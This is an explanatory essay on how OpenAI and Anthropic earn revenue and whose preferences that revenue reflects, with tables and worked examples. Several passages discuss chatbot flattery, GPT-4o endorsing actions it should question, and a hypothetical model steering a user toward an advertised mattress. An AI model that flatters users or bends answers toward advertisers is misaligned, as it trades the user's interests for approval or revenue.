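In October 2025, OpenAI said that changes to GPT-5 had cut by 65 per cent the rate of answers that did not fully comply with its guide to mental health conversations. OpenAI wrote the guide, made the changes and reported the result. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but they found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and said it had since made them more reliable there.

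In January 2026, OpenAI argued that its newer models were ready to replace GPT-4o, citing its own count that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. That shift is weak evidence that people preferred the newer model, since choosing GPT-4o took both a subscription and an extra step in every chat. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

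Those controls could give GPT-4o's admirers some of what they missed without the same risk. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, agreement affected people's judgement of a dispute, but a friendly tone did not. A model could therefore be warm and still tell users they were in the wrong. Testing whether GPT-5.2 does this would require counting how often it endorses actions it should question. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require such a test before release, but OpenAI's January announcement includes no such figure.

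## Whose demand AI company revenue counts

Subscriptions were the only signal OpenAI received about GPT-4o that cost users money. An AI company's revenue can include these subscriptions along with payments from businesses, software developers and advertisers. If a company chose how its models behave based on revenue, a few large customers could count for more than millions of individual users.

### Who pays the two companies

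Between July and September 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in almost $17 billion. Anthropic's figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The figure for OpenAI, a private company, comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and from an interview with its finance chief, Sarah Friar, covered in Chinese by 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

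Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much text Claude processes. Customers paying by use brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and described in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that the company is not building an advertising network.

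OpenAI has many more users and publishes less about who pays. Its president, Greg Brockman, says most of its revenue comes from corporate customers, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The company puts its advertising income at $3 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The user numbers below come from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

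| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 (unaudited) | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| From subscriptions | No separate figure | 17% in 2025 |
| From customers who pay by use | No separate figure | 83% in 2025 |
| From businesses | More than half (unaudited) | At least 74% in the first half of 2026 (unaudited) |
| From advertisers | About 6% (unaudited) | No advertising network |
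| Users or customers | 1.2 billion a week, of whom 100 million pay | About 40 million customers, businesses and consumers together |

The rows overlap because a business can buy subscriptions or pay by use. US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years but not for parts of a year, so it is safest to treat all the 2026 figures as unaudited.

The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $351 million in 2025. Subtracting those payments would have lowered its revenue for the year by about 8 per cent, so the difference in method probably explains only a small part of the $7 billion gap.

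The advertising percentage compares two annualised figures. OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue, about $50 billion in November, by adding income from current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. When a company is growing, this figure can be far higher than what customers paid over the past year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. Its actual revenue for that year was $13.07 billion, according to leaked documents described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

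### One customer and nine million subscribers

Suppose a company weighted each person's wishes by the money they bring in each year. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240. Free users pay nothing, but advertisers pay $3 billion to reach them, or about $2.70 for each of the 1.1 billion weekly users without a paid plan.

At the other end, five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue in that period was $33.24 billion, so the five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each, or $2.2 billion at a yearly rate. The table shows the range using figures from both companies.

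| Who | Brings in per year | Weight, if a $20 subscriber counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT user, own payments only | $0 | 0 |
| Free ChatGPT user, including advertising | $2.70 | 0.01 |
| $20 subscriber | $240 | 1 |
| Business spending $100,000 | $100,000 | 417 |
| Business spending $10 million | $10 million | About 42,000 |
| Average of Anthropic's five largest customers | $2.2 billion | About 9 million |

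About 250 customers each spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic. Weighting customers by revenue exaggerates the inequality between people, because a business buys on behalf of many of them. If, for example, 20,000 employees shared a $10 million annual contract, each would account for $500 a year, about as much as two subscribers. But whoever manages the contract decides for all of them whether to renew it, much as a food bank's manager bids at auction on behalf of the families it serves.

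Revenue also gives more weight to people in rich countries. The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025 but has only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so sales per person were roughly 40 times as high there as in the rest of the world. That gap reflects both how useful American businesses find Claude and how much they can spend. By Weitzman's condition, price is a poor guide to need when buyers' means differ this widely, unless their needs differ even more.

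### What a business notices

Revenue is still useful despite its unequal weights, because paying customers may know things about a model that its developer doesn't. For example, a food wholesaler might pay by use for a model to read its delivery notes. If the model reads one farm's handwritten 14 as 44, the warehouse manager will find out when she is thirty crates of lettuce short, and she might send that farm's notes to a rival's model from then on. The developer's income from the wholesaler would then fall slightly because its model misread the farmer's handwriting, which no survey of AI customers would have asked about.

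Her decision is also harder to fake than a good rating. People can click thumbs-up without spending anything, and the participants in PRISM-X never had to pay their bids. A business that pays $100,000 for AI has to give up something else it could have bought. Repeat purchases are even better evidence, because the buyer has already tried the product on its own work. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which suggests that customers who were already buying Claude a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold.

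*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending at any time. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but at the end of November its annualised revenue was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast for the quarter. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the weak reception of the next model, GPT-6.2, was a large part of the reason. If they are right, customers' opinion of the new model affected OpenAI's revenue within weeks.

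Competition on price also suggests that customers can switch. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that many businesses and developers were turning to less sophisticated models, including free-to-download ones from China, to save money. In early July OpenAI released Luna at a fifth of the price of its best model, Sol, and before the end of the month it cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. OpenAI would have had much less reason to do this if its customers could not switch.

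This evidence is indirect. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent while OpenAI's accelerated, but both companies were still growing. Their totals don't show how many customers switched from one to the other or used both.

### Why spending falls

In Hayek's example, the tin users could respond to a higher price without knowing its cause, but a developer that loses revenue has to know the cause before it can fix the problem. The wholesaler may have spent less because of the handwriting, because a rival was cheaper or because the farm stopped growing lettuce. To find out, the developer would have to ask her or examine the tasks she stopped sending.

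Some customers may leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic said the decision could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, according to Fortune (2026). If a military contractor dropped Claude because of the label, the loss would look the same in the accounts as a cancellation over bad advice.

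Higher spending can be ambiguous too. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the businesses that supply most of Anthropic's revenue pay by the token, a small unit of text. Suppose two models do a job equally well at the same price per token, but one uses a million tokens and the other two million. The second brings in twice as much revenue until the customer notices. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and check their own work, have already pushed up costs for businesses and developers. Some corporate customers are resisting token-based pricing and demanding clearer returns, according to Jacobs. Part of the ninefold rise in existing customers' spending may therefore come from more text per task rather than more work done.

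### One payment for many behaviours

A subscriber who moves a single task elsewhere still pays the same price. Suppose she values ChatGPT's help with coding at $30 a month and would pay $5 a month to avoid its flattery. She still pays the $20 subscription, and would cancel only if avoiding the flattery were worth more to her than the $10 difference between the value of the coding help and the price.

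Cancellations therefore come mainly from people who were barely willing to subscribe. Suppose 1,000 people value the coding help at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. At a price of $20, 800 of them subscribe and the company earns $16,000 a month. A new version then flatters its users, which makes it worth $5 a month less to each of them. The 50 people who valued the help at between $20 and $25 cancel, and revenue falls by $1,000. But subscribers lose $3,875 in total, because the 750 who stay lose $5 each and the 50 who leave lose the $2.50 they had gained, on average, from subscribing.

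Revenue can also rise when a change makes users worse off overall. Suppose instead that flattery makes the plan worth $5 more to people who value the coding help at less than $25, and $5 less to everyone else. Nobody cancels, and 50 people who valued the plan at between $15 and $20 now join. Revenue rises by $1,000, so a company that watched only its revenue would keep the flattery. But the newcomers and the existing subscribers who like flattery gain only $375 in total, while the other 750 subscribers lose $3,750.

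OpenAI is also adding features to the $20 plan. In December 2026 it added "dots", agents that can watch a user's email and calendar and browse the web without being asked. If fewer people cancel that month, OpenAI cannot tell from subscribers' payments whether they like the agents, tolerate them or never switched them on.

When the wholesaler pays by use, its spending can distinguish between some behaviours, because it can withdraw one task and leave the rest. But a business that buys several products from the same company may put up with a weakness in one because it needs another. More than half of Anthropic's customers at the $100,000 level used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025.

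### What customers gain above the price

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Before the flattering update in the example, the 800 subscribers valued the coding help at an average of $60 a month and paid $20. Their total surplus was $32,000 a month, twice the company's revenue.

The whole benefit to free users is surplus. If ChatGPT were worth only $1 a month to each of the 1.1 billion weekly users without a paid plan, the total would be about $13 billion a year, more than four times what advertisers pay. A change that doubled this benefit might add almost nothing to revenue.

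A price cut can benefit customers while reducing the seller's revenue. After an 80 per cent cut, customers must use a model five times as much for the seller to earn the same amount. If they use Luna only three times as much, OpenAI's income from it drops by 40 per cent, although customers are getting more work done for less money. The weak autumn sales, which seemed to show what customers thought of GPT-6.2, could partly reflect lower prices, though the Journal's sources did not mention this.

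OpenAI's customers also pay for less than half of what the company spends. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The company can lose money overall without losing money on every answer. In 2025, its revenue exceeded the $7.5 billion direct cost of providing its services, but research and development cost another $19.2 billion.

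Investors cover such losses in the hope that future customers will pay more. The models OpenAI develops with their money therefore reflect its guesses about future demand as well as what people buy now. Anthropic is closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on almost $17 billion of revenue in the same quarter.

### What advertisers pay for

OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, two years after Altman called advertising a "last resort". The company had planned to start with free users and subscribers to Go, a newer tier. By August, advertising revenue was on track for $1 billion a year, and it later reached an annualised $3 billion.

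Advertisers pay for the chance to sell something, and selling it may conflict with what a user needs. Suppose a woman with back pain asks whether she should buy a new mattress. A candid answer that exercise would probably help more is worth $4 to her and earns OpenAI nothing. An answer that steers her towards a mattress is worth $1 to her and earns OpenAI $2 from an advertiser. If OpenAI chose answers by revenue, she would get the one worth less to her.

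A company can sell advertising without letting it affect answers, and the revenue figures are not evidence that OpenAI does otherwise. But even ads kept separate from answers give the company a reason to keep people talking, because longer conversations offer more chances to show ads. Return visits and long sessions would then bring in money directly, though they were weak evidence of whether GPT-4o was good for its users.

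Advertising gives free users some weight in a company's revenue, but that weight depends on what advertisers will pay to reach them, not on how much they want a better answer. A jeweller will pay more to reach someone who can afford a necklace, however trivial that person's question. OpenAI also needs to please advertisers. In November it introduced tools that let companies manage their presence on its platform, monitor customers' engagement and use AI agents to approach prospective buyers.

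### People who did not choose the product

Employees often use AI that someone else has bought. OpenAI's dots are on by default for its Enterprise customers. An employee who finds them intrusive can complain but cannot cancel the company's contract. AI also affects people who do not use it, such as a job applicant whose letter an AI system rejects or a colleague who has to check a careless AI-written report.

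Sometimes people buy a product mainly because others have it. Suppose 100 people apply for ten equally good jobs, and getting one is worth $5,000 to each of them. An AI tool will polish an application for $20. If everyone else uses it, an applicant who doesn't has an 8 per cent chance of a job rather than 10 per cent, a loss worth $100. So all 100 applicants pay, and the seller earns $2,000, but there are still only ten jobs. If the polishing does not help employers choose better people, each applicant would be $20 better off if nobody could buy the tool.

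The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his co-authors found a similar trap among TikTok and Instagram users. People wanted to be paid to quit the apps on their own, but would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A person can therefore want to keep a product and still prefer a world without it, and revenue reflects only the wish to keep it. The study does not show how common such traps are with AI, because it concerned social media, where one drawback of leaving is missing what friends are doing.

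The largest possible harms could fall on people who have never bought anything from an AI company. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such risks might reduce revenue through lawsuits, new laws or customers who object. But people who aren't customers can't cancel a subscription in protest, and compensating them after a disaster might be impossible.

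### A public purpose and $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance investors' profits with developing AI for the benefit of humanity. An independent body elects most of its board. These rules give the directors grounds to turn down profitable business, but they do not specify how much revenue the company should give up for a given public benefit.

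Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and related infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or about 15 years of revenue at its November rate. Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts, but many require payment whether or not it uses the computers.

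Both companies therefore need revenue to grow quickly, and a large customer can make it expensive to refuse what it wants. Suppose one of Anthropic's five largest customers threatens to leave unless the company makes a change that would drive away a million $20 subscribers. Refusing would cost about $2.2 billion a year on average, while agreeing would cost $240 million.
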